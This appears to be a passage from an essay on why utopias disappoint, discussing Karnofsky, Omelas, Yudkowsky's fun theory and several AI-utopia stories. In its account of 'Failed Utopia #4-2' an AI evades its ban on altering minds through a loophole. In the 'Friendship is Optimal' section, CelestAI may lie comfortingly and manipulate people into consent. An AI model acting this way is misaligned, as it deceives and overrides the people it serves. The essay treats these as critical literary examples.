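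In a world nearer the conservative end, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and violence does no permanent damage. People devote themselves to art, games and science far beyond what is possible today. In one artwork, the audience lives through the first fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart, then wanders into a bar and hears exactly the right song. Critics call the whole experience a "song" and judge it as one. People still argue about taste, envy each other and fail at things they badly wanted to do. In a more radical version, meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone calmer and less jealous. Karnofsky thinks this version already has a little of the dullness and strangeness usual in descriptions of utopia.

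He hopes to convince readers that some point on the spectrum would satisfy them. The spectrum makes the trade-off clear, since each step brings new benefits and takes away something familiar, but a satisfying point may not exist. A reader might find the early steps too small to count as utopia and feel that every later one takes away too much.

Karnofsky's confidence comes from history. People have usually changed the world gradually, found out what each change was like, and dropped some of them. He says it is entirely reasonable to resist a very different world without going through that process, and he expects the process to lead somewhere better than anything he could describe, so he doesn't offer any of his worlds as a plan. He describes them to keep people from dismissing the long-run future just because every account of it sounds unpleasant.

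### Conflict, hidden costs and distrust

Stories need conflict, which may partly explain why utopias make bad ones, but it can't be the only reason. Karnofsky considers *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, about a rich and peaceful interstellar civilisation, the most successful utopian visions today. Most of the action in both takes place where the good society meets a hostile one. But the winning entry in Karnofsky's poll was a paragraph with no plot, and it still averaged below 4.

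Descriptions of utopia might read badly because of human nature. In 2026 a LessWrong user, icely, asked in *icely's Shortform* why people seem unable to picture utopia. One commenter replied that "we are machines for doing things" and imagined a utopia for cars, a universe full of car washes with soft brushes, which seems to neglect what cars are for. On this view, dullness is a real defect in any utopia that leaves people nothing to do, and writers should be able to fix it by inventing better things to do, as Yudkowsky attempted in his fun theory.

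Readers may also assume that any perfect society is hiding something. Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a joyful city, then reveals that its happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a cellar. Readers often take the story as a debate about utilitarianism, the view that the right choice produces the most well-being overall. Typebar Magazine's *Three Walks Back to Omelas* sets out this reading.

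Niederman argues in *Omelas* that reading the story as mainly about the child leaves much of it unexplained. Almost two-thirds of the text describes the city without the child. The narrator keeps trying to make the place believable, saying "I wish I could convince you" and inviting readers to change whatever they like, even offering to add an orgy. The narrator asks whether readers now accept the city and its joy, assumes they don't, and only then describes the child. On this account, the child is there because readers won't believe in happiness until they learn that someone suffers for it.

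Several writers have arrived at this interpretation separately. icely quotes one who was about to publish it when the blogger Scott Alexander linked to a similar reading in April 2026, and who then heard of two more. Their agreement makes the interpretation plausible for the story, but it tells us less about readers in general. Omelas is also an odd test of whether people can believe in happiness, because Le Guin names no characters in the city and leaves even its technology undecided. Readers may doubt the city's happiness because they have so little to believe in. In N. K. Jemisin's "The Ones Who Stay and Fight", one of the responses that *The Ones Who Can't Walk Away* (2021) mentions, a city's happiness also depends on harming people. Its officials kill those who pick up the idea that some lives matter less than others.

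A reader can suspect that Omelas hides some harm without disliking the city. Someone who thinks it is too good to be true may wish it were true, and would have no complaint if the cellar turned out to be empty.

Readers sometimes distrust the person describing the utopia. Another commenter in icely's thread pointed out that many people who preached imminent utopia had bad intentions, and that Soviet propaganda promised abundance through automation. Salon (2023) adds that every imagined utopia deliberately leaves someone out, as a Christian heaven that admitted atheists would no longer be heaven, so people should always ask whom a vision is for. Not every utopia does this, since a world without cancer leaves nobody out, but the question is still worth asking of any author who prescribes a way of life. Miah asked Bostrom's narrator a similar question.

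Some utopian writers distrust their own visions. In the Society for Utopian Studies' *2018 SUS Conference Abstracts* (2018), the literary scholar Naomi Jacobs discusses *Always Coming Home*, a later utopia by Le Guin. In the book, a figure named Pandora worries that making everything fit too precisely would produce only "doll people", and an archivist from the future society tells her that the vision is "a mere dream dreamed in a bad time". Jacobs suggests that this unease may be common in the genre, and that it shows in the old device of having a local guide explain the society. Karnofsky encountered open hostility to the idea of utopia at one of the society's conferences, where people often used "utopian" to mean naive enough to think one knows how the world should be, and one person associated the idea with totalitarianism.

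The poll fits the idea that readers distrust whoever is in charge. The government-centred utopia failed even with a left-leaning audience, while the winning one required readers to trust hardly anyone. But homogeneity would also explain the scores. A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving several groups the same description attributed to different sources, such as a government, a company and a novelist. Another group could read a version that includes a modest drawback. If that version scored higher than the perfect one, it would be some evidence from outside literature for reading Omelas as a story about disbelief.

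### Hard to write, unpleasant to read, bad to live in

Orwell moved quickly from the failures of writers to a judgement about life. He observed that spiritualists could not describe any activity in the next world that a thinking person would find endurable. From many such cases he concluded that whoever tries to imagine perfection "simply reveals his own emptiness". But a utopia that is hard to write is not necessarily unpleasant to read about, and one that is unpleasant to read about is not necessarily bad to live in.

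Even authors as able as Swift and Wells failed at writing utopia, which is good evidence that it is hard to do. Karnofsky's poll provides some evidence that people don't much enjoy reading about utopia, at least in short descriptions. Neither is much evidence about what living in one would be like, because a very good week with close friends, in which nothing goes wrong, would still make a poor story.

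Karnofsky is therefore right that a bad description doesn't count against the future it describes. But anyone could use this defence, including the rulers of *Brave New World*. A reader's dislike may be a sign of a real fault in the society, so it helps to ask whether a better description would remove the dislike. A fuller account of *Walden Two* might introduce people who love their tennis, but it could not remove the Code or the ban on saying thank you, because they are part of how the community works. Dullness and strangeness often come from what an author left out. When everyone in a utopia seems to live the same way, the author may have shown only one of many ways of life, or the society may allow only one.

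## Fun theory and stories about flawed good endings

Yudkowsky thought that better design could keep utopia from being dull. Between December 2008 and January 2009, he wrote a series of posts on fun theory in response to a common objection to life extension and other transhumanist projects, that people who lived for thousands of years with every need met would be bored. According to LessWrong, critics occasionally use this objection against the whole Enlightenment ideal of a better future. Yudkowsky asked whether a society could keep life interesting even for minds far more capable than ours.

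He also used fun theory to argue against religious explanations of evil. Some believers argue that God permits suffering so that people can have freedom, responsibility and self-reliance. Yudkowsky agreed that these things matter, but thought a benevolent designer would have provided them much better than the present world does. In fun theory, a good world can therefore include difficulty, but this doesn't justify the difficulties people face now.

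### The laws and the mistakes behind them

In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky condensed the series into advice for novelists and futurists. Most of the laws guard against a particular mistake, such as judging a utopia by the moment when people hear the good news. A tired peasant would be delighted to learn that he need never work again, but two months later he might not be having much fun. Yudkowsky tells authors to picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to utopia for a while.

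Another mistake, for Yudkowsky, is to abolish all work along with the drudgery. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, so he wants people to clear away dull tasks to make room for better challenges. The law on living by your own strength addresses a related failure, a future in which people rely increasingly on "neat buttons" and understand them less. Hunter-gatherers, by contrast, strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes. Yudkowsky fears that button-pressers would grow weaker, and wants the inhabitants of a good future to seem more formidable than we are. They may still use any tool they understand how to build.

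Under the law of continuous improvement, each person's life should keep getting better, because people get used to good things and a life that stays at one high level may come to feel ordinary. This law is hard to satisfy over a very long life. A life that improved by 1% a year would be about 21,000 times better after a thousand years. The total could stay within some limit if the improvements kept shrinking, but eventually they would be too small to notice. Part of Yudkowsky's answer is that people should slowly become more intelligent. They would tire of old pleasures sooner, but could take on challenges they could not understand before.

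Yudkowsky also thinks people should look forward to these improvements without knowing exactly what they will be, because knowing every detail in advance would spoil much of the pleasure. A caretaker who arranged everyone's life would do further damage, because people would no longer need to plan for themselves. He suggests stable rules that are the same for everyone, so that the good comes from choosing the rules well rather than from adjusting individual lives.

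The last of these mistakes is to give everyone an artificially perfect romantic partner. Yudkowsky thinks other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and that sympathy makes dealing with them unlike solving any other puzzle. People who needed one another less would have simpler and poorer lives.

### Why one missing value can matter so much

LessWrong calls fun theory part of the complexity of value thesis, which holds that human values don't reduce to a single thing such as pleasure. People also want love, learning, beauty and challenge. An AI that maximised pleasure alone might stimulate the right parts of everyone's brain forever, and nobody would do anything else.

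Yudkowsky claimed that a future could get almost everything right and still be ruined by one omission. In his example, beings who shared every human value but never got bored might relive one superb experience forever.

Whether he is right depends partly on how values combine. Suppose a good life has ten equally important ingredients. If their contributions add up, a life missing one is still nine-tenths as good, but if they multiply, that life is worth nothing. Many ingredients seem closer to the first case, since people live well without music or romance. Boredom seems closer to the second, because without it people would have no reason to seek the variety that friendship, learning and art all depend on.

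The claim is more convincing when a powerful AI is in charge. A town planner who forgets to mention friendship will not usually abolish it, but an AI that maximises a fixed list of values will give up any amount of an unlisted value for a slight gain in a listed one. The forgotten value may therefore disappear altogether.

### The Culture's superior machines

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels break one of Yudkowsky's laws. AIs called Minds run the Culture's ships and habitats and are far more capable than the humans who live there. Yudkowsky complains that such "gods" take away a human's status as the main character, which he thinks is bad in fiction and probably in life. He makes the same complaint about C. S. Lewis's Narnia.

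Yudkowsky saw two solutions: people could change their emotions so that they didn't mind being unnecessary, or they could keep godlike AIs out of human affairs. A novelist with human readers can only use the second. In real life, he thought, people could probably build powerful AIs that were neither sentient nor meddlesome. He thought that competing with six billion other humans was already bad for us, even without such AIs, because our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where many people could be the best at something.

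Chess offers some support for keeping machines out of human activities. Computers have outplayed the world's best players for decades, yet people still enjoy the game, and tournaments forbid computer help. But the result of a chess game has little effect outside chess. If a hospital barred a machine that diagnosed patients better than its doctors, just to keep the doctors important, patients would die. Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* is about what purpose people could have once machines did everything better.

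### "Failed Utopia #4-2"

Yudkowsky published this short story five days before the laws. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell on Mars, young again, beside the most beautiful woman he has ever seen. A withered figure explains that it is an AI. Its programmer told it to make people happy and added 107 precautions, including that it must never want to lie or tamper with human minds. The AI worked out that men and women can make each other somewhat happy, but not as happy as possible, so it sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away. It then created ideal partners for both, including the woman in the cell, who is five minutes old.

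The AI has also ended ageing and made lethal violence impossible. Food is plentiful, but there is no industry, so people will need decades to rebuild the technology to reach each other. Stephen has lost his wife and daughter, and he had no choice about any of it. The AI knows that humans would never have wanted this, but its programmer did not make it care. One precaution does work, a rule that the AI must shut down once 90% of humanity wants it dead. It vanishes at the end of the conversation, but its changes remain.

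Life on Mars obeys several of Yudkowsky's laws. The men have hard and useful work, will build their own tools, and no longer live under a god. But the AI has replaced their wives with partners made to suit them. It has also evaded the ban on tampering with minds by giving Stephen a perfect companion and decades of separation from his wife, which it expects to change his feelings without it altering his brain.

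Many readers liked the ending, which Yudkowsky found a bit shocking. They pointed out that nobody would age or die by violence, and some said they preferred the story's world to the present one. Others thought about the fathers, sisters and friends they would lose. One reader was most horrified that people would soon be too happy to want to reunite. Yudkowsky suspected his readers of being contrary, but he admitted that he would probably press a button to replace the present world with the story's, because people were dying and the swap would give humanity more time to build a better AI.

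Much of this disagreement came from whether readers compared Mars with the present, which made it look like a rescue, or with what a better AI could have done, which made it look like a disaster. Some also disagreed about whether later happiness can justify a change that people would have refused. Stephen may well be content in a year, but that would be little evidence that the change was good, since someone whose brain an AI had stimulated into constant bliss would be content too.

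In *Seq Rerun Failed Utopia 42*, a later discussion of the story, a reader objected that it treats women only as romantic partners and never mentions female colleagues or board game rivals. Another replied that the AI's blindness was the whole point. That is a good defence of the AI's part but a weaker one of Stephen's, since he is supposed to be an ordinary man and thinks only of his wife.

### "Friendship Is Optimal"

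The AI in *Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, has a goal much closer to what people want. In the plot summary on TV Tropes, a fan-written guide, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and an AI expert named Hanna builds CelestAI to run it. CelestAI's one basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", and it must also get people's consent. It grows far more powerful than anyone planned, and people upload their minds to live as ponies in its simulated world, Equestria.

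*Varieties of Doom*, a 2025 essay on the different things people fear from AI, describes how CelestAI creates a circle of friends for each newly uploaded human. These friends are full people with as much moral worth as the human, but they exist to suit that human's life. CelestAI could keep everyone company itself, but the essay suggests that it doesn't because most people would resent being constantly reminded of its superiority. CelestAI thus addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about the Culture by keeping its superiority out of sight.

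Equestria's inhabitants get friendship, long lives and whatever challenges they value. But CelestAI harvests all the matter it can reach in the universe outside, and fans on TV Tropes wonder how many other species it has wiped out. They also ask what would stop it from telling comforting lies to anyone in Equestria who worried about this. Hanna badly wants to believe she has not made a terrible mistake, which gives CelestAI a reason to reassure her whether or not she has made one. Consent to uploading is also doubtful because, as TV Tropes notes, CelestAI understands people so well that it could arrange events until almost anyone agreed.

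Another problem is that CelestAI doesn't judge the values it satisfies. A sadist could torment sentient ponies forever, as long as friendship was involved in some way. Fun theory allows people to discard values they reject on reflection, such as bloodlust, but someone has to decide what counts as reflection, and CelestAI could influence that too.

Some readers had to be told that the story was cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment. *Varieties of Doom* argues that its main effect has been to make readers long for "pony heaven". *Friendship is Optimal*, a post on a forum for another science-fiction setting, calls the humans "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" to survive as recognisable minds with their values satisfied, given how badly such projects could go, though its author would still want much tighter rules on consent. Whether the ending seems good depends a good deal on whom a reader counts.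 Readers who consider only the uploaded humans may see a paradise with an odd theme, but it is hard to call the ending good if the lost civilisations are included.

Iceman has since retracted the story as a forecast. According to *Varieties of Doom*, he now argues that large language models work "nothing like" CelestAI, because they learn human values from text instead of pursuing the single mathematical goal Yudkowsky predicted. *Varieties of Doom* says he gave up on the story too early. If Iceman is right, the story is less useful as a warning about how an AI might go wrong. Its questions about consent would remain, since a persuasive AI could wear down people's resistance without a single fixed goal.

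### "The Gentle Romance"

Ngo's list of improvements for utopia gave relationships a central place. In his story "The Gentle Romance", a lonely man "discovers a profound connection through his neural interface", according to NetGalley's *The Gentle Romance* (2025). It is the title story of a collection of 22 stories. In *Book Announcement*, Ngo (2025) described their common thread as the struggle to "hold onto our identities" amid radical change.

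This premise begins with one man's loneliness, while the other two stories begin with a goal for all humanity. An interface that adapted to his brain would in effect optimise for his feeling of connection. He would gain company, but he might lose his need for other people, and possibly a clear sense of where he ends and the machine begins. Both losses conflict with Yudkowsky's laws. Yudkowsky advises authors to change the environment before they change minds, and a device connected to the brain makes it hard to change only the environment.

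*Varieties of Doom* describes a wider version of this fear, that no human desire will be "better satisfied by another human than by a machine". That might be very good news for a lonely man, but worse for anyone who had hoped he would need them. A connection with a machine that made him readier for human friendship would fit Yudkowsky's laws much better than one that replaced it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, praised the collection as "engaging and grounded in real ideas about the future", and a reader could agree whether they found the romance happy or sad.

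### Design constraints or one author's tastes

In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) went through the laws and found many she would not want to live under. She wrote regularly on LessWrong and shared most of its hopes for the future, so she wasn't objecting to utopia itself. She argued that laws everyone must follow forever have to be beyond criticism, and she doubted that anyone could write such a list for people who differ so much.

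She saw no need for life to keep improving. If it were wonderful, people could "carry on forever", and if they grew tired of it, it hadn't really stayed wonderful. She responded to the law on pleasant surprises only with a scream. On living by one's own strength, she asked what had happened to the things people do for each other, since even hunter-gatherers listened to music others played and carried things in baskets others wove. She said she might want to play the flute now and leave the whittling for her seventeenth century. In the comments, she added that she didn't want to eat bugs for fifty years while she worked out how to fire ceramics.

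She objected most to an AI withholding help. If it could get her out of trouble and chose not to, she would resent that as she had resented busywork at school, because she would know someone had decided she was better off without the help. She could accept a good future that was frightening, but thought a disappointing one would be "terribly sad".

Some of the laws are milder than Alicorn made them sound. Yudkowsky had written that surroundings should engage the senses and the body, and that the savannah did this more than a windowless office does. Robert Miles, a commenter, pointed out that this is a comparison and not a plan to send everyone to the savannah. Alicorn replied that offices at least have air conditioning. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, made a more important correction. He wrote that the laws are meant to train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, not to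 be enforced by an AI. He argued that any simple set of rules will have faults like the ones Alicorn found, so designers should instead give an AI a way to work out what the rules ought to be.

Nesov's reading makes the laws easier to defend but less useful as a target. They rule out many futures, but they include no steps towards a good one and no way to measure progress. Yudkowsky left satisfying them all at once "as an exercise to the reader". The laws do bear on what to research now, since anyone who takes "Failed Utopia #4-2" seriously has a reason to prefer research on how AIs can learn what people value over research on writing longer lists of prohibitions.

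One compromise is to let people choose, so that those who enjoy whittling can whittle and Alicorn can have her flute. *A Free Utopia* proposed replacing fun theory with a few rules of freedom, chiefly that nobody may restrict anyone else's. Someone, apparently Alicorn, replied by repudiating any association with the idea and saying that fun theory existed to prevent errors like this. Yudkowsky had already argued that extra options can do harm. He thought that a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to take it, and that someone surrounded by dangerous temptations has to resist every one of them for a lifetime.

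Yudkowsky's point about temptations is the stronger of the two, since it is harder to give up smoking in a house full of cigarettes. His claim about shortcuts is less certain, because people still climb mountains that have a railway to the top. Psychologists could test how much an easy way out spoils a difficult task, and for whom, though no experiment could show that Alicorn ought to want to make her own flute. If the shortcut spoils the task for almost everyone, Yudkowsky has found a constraint that designers should respect. If it bothers only some people, they could agree among themselves not to use it and leave it open to everyone else.

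## Would a good future disturb us?

In his laws of fun, Yudkowsky treats dullness as a fault that better design can fix. *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), which he published two weeks earlier, gives another explanation for why utopias disappoint. He wrote that authors who want to show how wonderful life would be under their own politics make it comforting and safe, but that a future that had gone well would unsettle present-day people "because it is better". He meant that the good things themselves would be hard to accept, not that the future would have a hidden flaw, like the child in the cellar in Omelas, or that people would have reached it by cruel methods.

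### From Benjamin Franklin to the far future

Yudkowsky imagines someone dropping Benjamin Franklin into the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks that much of it would still frighten and disgust him. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Parts of our world would frighten a thoughtful person from the eighteenth century.
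2. Some of those parts are real improvements.
3. A much better future is at least as far from us as we are from the eighteenth century.
4. So that future will contain improvements that frighten us.

People easily underrate the first premise because they are used to their own time. In an earlier post, *Why is the Future So Absurd?*, Yudkowsky blamed hindsight, which makes history look like a series of steps towards a normal present. Films from around 1950, in which a man might slap a woman, seem more alien to him than recent films set centuries in the future. One reader replied that Franklin would find today's world less shocking than most people now alive do, since he had an unusually flexible mind and had wished to be preserved in Madeira wine so he could see the future. But most of Franklin's contemporaries were less adventurous, and the premise holds if even one thoughtful person would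 be frightened.

The second premise is also easy to accept. Heart transplants have saved many lives, but the idea of cutting out a patient's heart and sewing in a dead stranger's would probably have horrified most people in 1750. Nuclear weapons would have horrified the same people, with good reason. They could not have told from their horror alone which of the two was an improvement.

The third premise is the weakest. A world without cancer, hunger or war would be far better than ours, and hardly anyone would find it shocking. People today are also more used to rapid change than Franklin's generation was. But many of the larger gains that Bostrom and others hope for, such as an end to ageing or minds that run on computers, already disturb many people. The premise is therefore plausible for futures that change what people are, but doubtful for futures that only remove familiar evils.

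### Two conclusions and a test

The weak conclusion from this argument is that being disturbed by a future is poor evidence against it. The strong conclusion is that a vision which disturbs nobody probably doesn't describe a very good future. Yudkowsky's contrast between a "reassuring, unsurprising, and dull" utopia and a scary eutopia suggests the strong conclusion, although his example mostly supports the weak one.

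Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, can test both. It compares how often the evidence would turn up if a claim were true with how often it would turn up if the claim were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 possible futures are good, and that an honest description would disturb us in 80% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. Then 240 good futures and 665 bad ones are disturbing. If a future disturbs us, the probability that it is good is

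(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27.

The probability that the future is good was 0.30 before we reacted, so our reaction barely changed it. This supports the weak conclusion, but only because the example assumes that most good futures would disturb us. If only 20% of good futures did, the probability would fall to about 0.08, and our discomfort would be a useful warning. The comparison with Franklin gives a reason to use the example's higher figure.

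The original example counts against the strong conclusion. Only 95 of its futures don't disturb us, but 60 of those are good, so learning that a future doesn't disturb us raises the probability that it is good from 0.30 to about 0.63.

Yudkowsky had already explained in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* why nobody can count both reassurance and disturbance as evidence against a future being good. The probabilities people might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely they are to reach each one, must average to the probability they started with. Here the average is 0.905 × 0.265 + 0.095 × 0.632, which is 0.30. If a reassuring description lowered the probability that a future is good, a disturbing one would have to raise it. But Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non-sequiturs. He also points out that most possible changes are for the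 worse, so very few discomforts come from things getting better.

A narrower version of the strong conclusion holds if "very good" means more than "better than today". Suppose the 1,000 futures include 100 superb ones, 300 that are modestly better than the present and 600 bad ones, and that 95% of both the superb and the bad futures would disturb us, but only 20% of the modest ones. Of the 275 futures that don't disturb us, 5 are superb, 240 are modest and 30 are bad. If a future doesn't disturb us, the chance that it is superb therefore falls from 10% to about 2%, and the chance that it is bad falls from 60% to about 11%. A comfortable future is then probably only modestly better than the present, though someone whose main aim is to avoid catastrophe should be pleased with it. Being disturbed is still a poor sign that a future is superb, since it raises the chance only from 10% to about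 13%.

These calculations treat "us" as one person, but the strong conclusion is about a vision that disturbs *nobody*. If each of 50 readers independently had a 20% chance of disliking something in a detailed world, the chance that none would object would be about one in 70,000. Real readers share many tastes, so the true chance is higher. Even so, when a vision disturbs no one in a large and varied audience, the most likely reason is that its author left out the details, as in "everyone flourishes."

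It also matters what people find disturbing. Inhabitants who are miserable and can't leave might appear in 60% of bad futures and 5% of good ones. A description that shows this would lower the probability that the future is good from 0.30 to about 0.03. A strange custom that the inhabitants freely keep up is much weaker evidence. The weak conclusion therefore applies to shock at unfamiliar things, and is no reason to ignore evidence of suffering.

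### Building a weirdtopia

Yudkowsky's next post, *Building Weirdtopia*, turned the idea into a writing exercise. He observed that utopias and dystopias both confirm what their authors already believed. A libertarian can write about a utopia of free enterprise or a dystopia of regulation and feel proved right by either. So he asked readers to write a utopia and a dystopia for some part of life, and then a "weirdtopia" that fits neither set of expectations.

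His example was public understanding of science. In his utopia, every child over nine understands evolution, and crowds treat great scientists like rock stars. In the dystopia, people think science is boring and possibly treasonous. In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret to avoid spoiling the surprises, and they join research groups through frightening initiation rituals. Someone who knows only basic science will have personally made a revolutionary discovery in it, but can't compare notes with anyone else.

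He then described a utopia and a dystopia for each of economics, sex, government, technology and the mind, and left the weirdtopias blank. A novelist could fill them with anything that wasn't obvious, but a fun theorist had to invent a world at least arguably better than the utopia. One reader suggested choosing a president at random each year and never telling the person. Staff would follow the president and write down anything that sounded like a decree, and the decrees would take effect after the term ended. Another proposed an economy in which being rich is shameful, because people admire those who can live comfortably by their wits with very few possessions.

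Both suggestions are odd, but it is much harder to argue that they would be improvements. A president who doesn't know about the job can't sell favours, but also can't think through a policy. Keeping scientific discoveries secret would be monstrous if a cancer patient's doctors needed one that someone else had already made. The custom starts to look attractive only after people have cured the diseases and made life safe, when the main remaining use of science is the pleasure of working things out.

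Yudkowsky had tried the exercise on himself while planning a story. He disliked building a world that suited him but probably wouldn't suit others, so he added any arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. One was abolishing textbooks, which offended him because he loved the idea of science as public knowledge. The resulting world attracted him more than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to be voluntary and safe, "with clearly lighted exit signs". He started to think that textbooks might really take the fun out of science, and that personal competition, which he used to condemn for producing no overall gain, might be a legitimate motive.

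He may have changed his mind because he found real mistakes in his old views, or because he had grown fond of something he had spent a long time imagining. He took the second possibility seriously enough to warn against picturing one's ideal future in too much detail. He also cautioned that some of the beliefs people start with are correct, and that not every good idea is weird. The exercise can show authors which assumptions they have never questioned, but they need another way to find out whether those assumptions are wrong.

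### A custom meant to appal

In Yudkowsky's (2009) novella *Three Worlds Collide*, a human spaceship meets two alien species at the same star. The Babyeaters are intelligent and tell stories much as humans do, but they eat their own children, who die in agony. The Super Happy People have almost no suffering and want to rid the other two species of it, which would involve changing human minds. The Super Happy People are about as horrified by humans, who let their children feel pain, as humans are by the Babyeaters.

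Halfway through, readers learn that the human characters would horrify them too. The ship's Confessor, an adviser more than 500 years old, mentions to its commander, Akon, that sex without consent used to be illegal. Akon is amused and can't imagine what harm the law prevented. The Confessor says that when the younger generation repealed it, people who remembered the old world thought the future had gone wrong and nearly tried to overthrow the government. He now believes that people like him should advise and never rule, because "we remember too much disaster".

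Yudkowsky added a note that this was fiction and that he supported real-world laws against rape. In the comments, he explained that he had imagined a society that had moved the boundaries of consent but still had some. Readers guessed at the missing details, such as a device everyone carried that could stop an attacker. Another reader objected that explanations like these removed the shock the scene was meant to cause.

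The scene shows vividly how a change might look from both sides, but gives readers little reason to think the change was good. The Confessor has seen the results and accepts them, but Yudkowsky wrote the Confessor, just as Bostrom wrote his contented narrator. Nobody in the conversation speaks for a person who said no and was ignored. Akon may be unable to imagine the harm because it has disappeared or because his society no longer notices it, and the conversation would read much the same either way.

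Several readers thought the example was badly chosen. One woman complained that Yudkowsky had written a line about rape, which men have used to torture and dominate women, without considering what it meant. Another reader observed that many of the changes that would have offended earlier generations gave people more rights. Votes for women and the end of slavery did, but Akon's custom removes the right to refuse, so the success of those earlier changes provides very little support for it.

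Yudkowsky wrote *Three Worlds Collide* partly to illustrate a view in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean. The Confessor tells Akon that neither alien species is evidence that humanity has gone wrong, because the aliens "are not asking the same question we are". The crew is sure that eating babies is wrong but, as the novelist Peter Watts notes in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, has much more trouble than one might expect explaining why.

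The Confessor's advice poses a problem for the argument from Franklin. The aliens' contentment with their way of life does not show that it is right, so future humans' contentment with theirs can't either. Future humans would need to have reached their views in a way we have reason to trust.

### Could the argument excuse anything?

A tyrant could answer every critic by saying that great improvements always look terrible at first. If the critics went quiet, the tyrant could claim that they had been persuaded. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives a historical example of this kind of reasoning. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained in 1631 that accusers treated a bad life as proof of guilt and a good life as proof of pretence. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof of a woman's guilt.

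The weak conclusion doesn't support this, because it gives disturbance almost no weight in either direction. The tyrant would still have to show that people are healthy, can criticise the government and are free to leave. In practice, though, people can easily repeat "your disgust proves nothing" and forget the conditions attached to it. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* points out that people who dismissed predictions as absurd over the last few centuries did worse than if they had said "I don't know", and this point about forecasting is open to the same misuse. It is a good reason to expect a strange future, but a strange future may also be terrible.

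### Moral progress or moral drift

The second premise, that some of the changes that would frighten Franklin are improvements, may seem to assume that people today are good judges of improvement. Yudkowsky had raised this problem himself in *Whither Moral Progress?*. A character in one of his dialogues points out that if people measure progress by how close past values were to their own, even values that changed at random will seem to have progressed.

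In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagined a society with 26 values, each on a scale from −1 to +1. Every generation, each value moves up or down by 0.1 at random. The straight-line distance between one generation's values and those of the previous generation is then √(26 × 0.1²), or about 0.5. The typical distance from the values of ten generations ago is √10 times as great, or about 1.6. A historian in that society would see past values getting steadily closer to those of the historian's own day, even though the changes were random.

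Schwitzgebel suggested a way to test whether societies tend towards moral truth or their values merely drift. If societies tend towards moral truth, they should slowly approach some values, even from far away, and rarely leave them for long after reaching them. If values merely drift, no value should be hard to leave, and trends in different cultures should go in different directions. Researchers would have to compare the moral views of many cultures over centuries or millennia, which would be difficult to do well.

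Even a positive result could mislead. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that a random walk with momentum, in which trends tend to continue, would look like an arc. Schwitzgebel agreed and suggested comparing separate cultures, since momentum in one shouldn't carry the others along. He also accepted that capitalism might be pulling societies in one direction without improving them. The test can therefore show whether values have a direction, but someone would still have to argue that the direction is good.

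Some moral changes are better explained as corrections of factual mistakes than as drift. Paul Gowder, a commenter on *Whither Moral Progress?*, imagined a society that has always believed that beings with minds and social lives like its own deserve equal treatment. If it learns that a group it had mistreated has such minds, and starts treating the group as equals, its principle stays the same and its new knowledge gives it a reason not to go back. Much of the case against slavery and for women's rights fits this pattern, since defenders of the old order relied heavily on false claims about the people they excluded.

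In some cases, the argument also doesn't depend on moral progress. People in 1750 already thought it terrible for a child to die of smallpox. Vaccination would have disgusted many of them because it put matter from a sick cow into a healthy child, but it was an improvement by their own standards. Franklin's reaction to heart surgery would therefore support the weak conclusion even if every change in morality since his death had been random. Random drift in values is a much bigger problem for customs like Akon's, which look acceptable only because values have changed.

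### When our own values are at stake

Disturbance is sometimes the first sign that something people value is about to disappear. Yudkowsky's own fun theory relies on this, since its laws are meant to help readers notice what is wrong with a proposed utopia. Someone who had learned to discount every shock would find it hard to object to a future of beings who relive one superb experience forever. Those beings wouldn't object either, because they would no longer value what they had lost.

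But most people don't want to keep all their current values. Yudkowsky wasn't sure how much chimpanzees matter morally, and he could easily imagine a later civilisation that considered them people and condemned his generation for letting them die. He would want to know if he was wrong. People can welcome some changes to their values and resist others, depending on how the changes come about. Learning that chimpanzees have richer minds than we thought would be a good reason for people to change their values, but an operation that made them approve of whatever had been done to them would not, even though they could be equally sincere after either.

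### One step at a time

Karnofsky replies that although much of the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, someone who lived through all 300 years, one step at a time, might feel all right about it. If he is right, part of the visitor's horror comes from arriving suddenly. Yudkowsky himself was writing about people who arrive "without slow adaptation".

A reader of *Eutopia is Scary* gave a small example. Asked what might shock him in a better future, he guessed that people would have given up sexual fidelity and perhaps jealousy. He wrote that if he woke from suspended animation to find open relationships the norm, he would be "disgusted and afraid". He later changed his mind and began having open relationships himself, after deciding that he didn't like his own jealousy and watching how other people managed without exclusivity. He also suspected that he might be making up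 a flattering story about why he had changed. One person's account after a couple of months proves little, but he was able to see how others lived before he chose, and he could have gone back.

Karnofsky's reply depends on that freedom as well as on gradual change. He thinks many changes sound bad when readers imagine everybody making them, and better when people can choose for themselves. He imagines that people might one day be able to reach great emotional calm easily. Many would do so, others would complain that the world was losing much of what made it interesting, and some would decline. Nobody would have to decide in advance whether universal calm was a utopia or a nightmare.

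Small steps can also lead somewhere terrible. People get used to bad conditions as well as good ones, and each generation takes the world it grew up in as its starting point. No one has lived through 300 years of change, so societies have adapted partly because the people who were horrified died. In the Confessor's society, the oldest members don't die, so only the young may govern. If people stopped ageing, society would have to either persuade those horrified by change or take power away from them, and Yudkowsky's characters chose the second.

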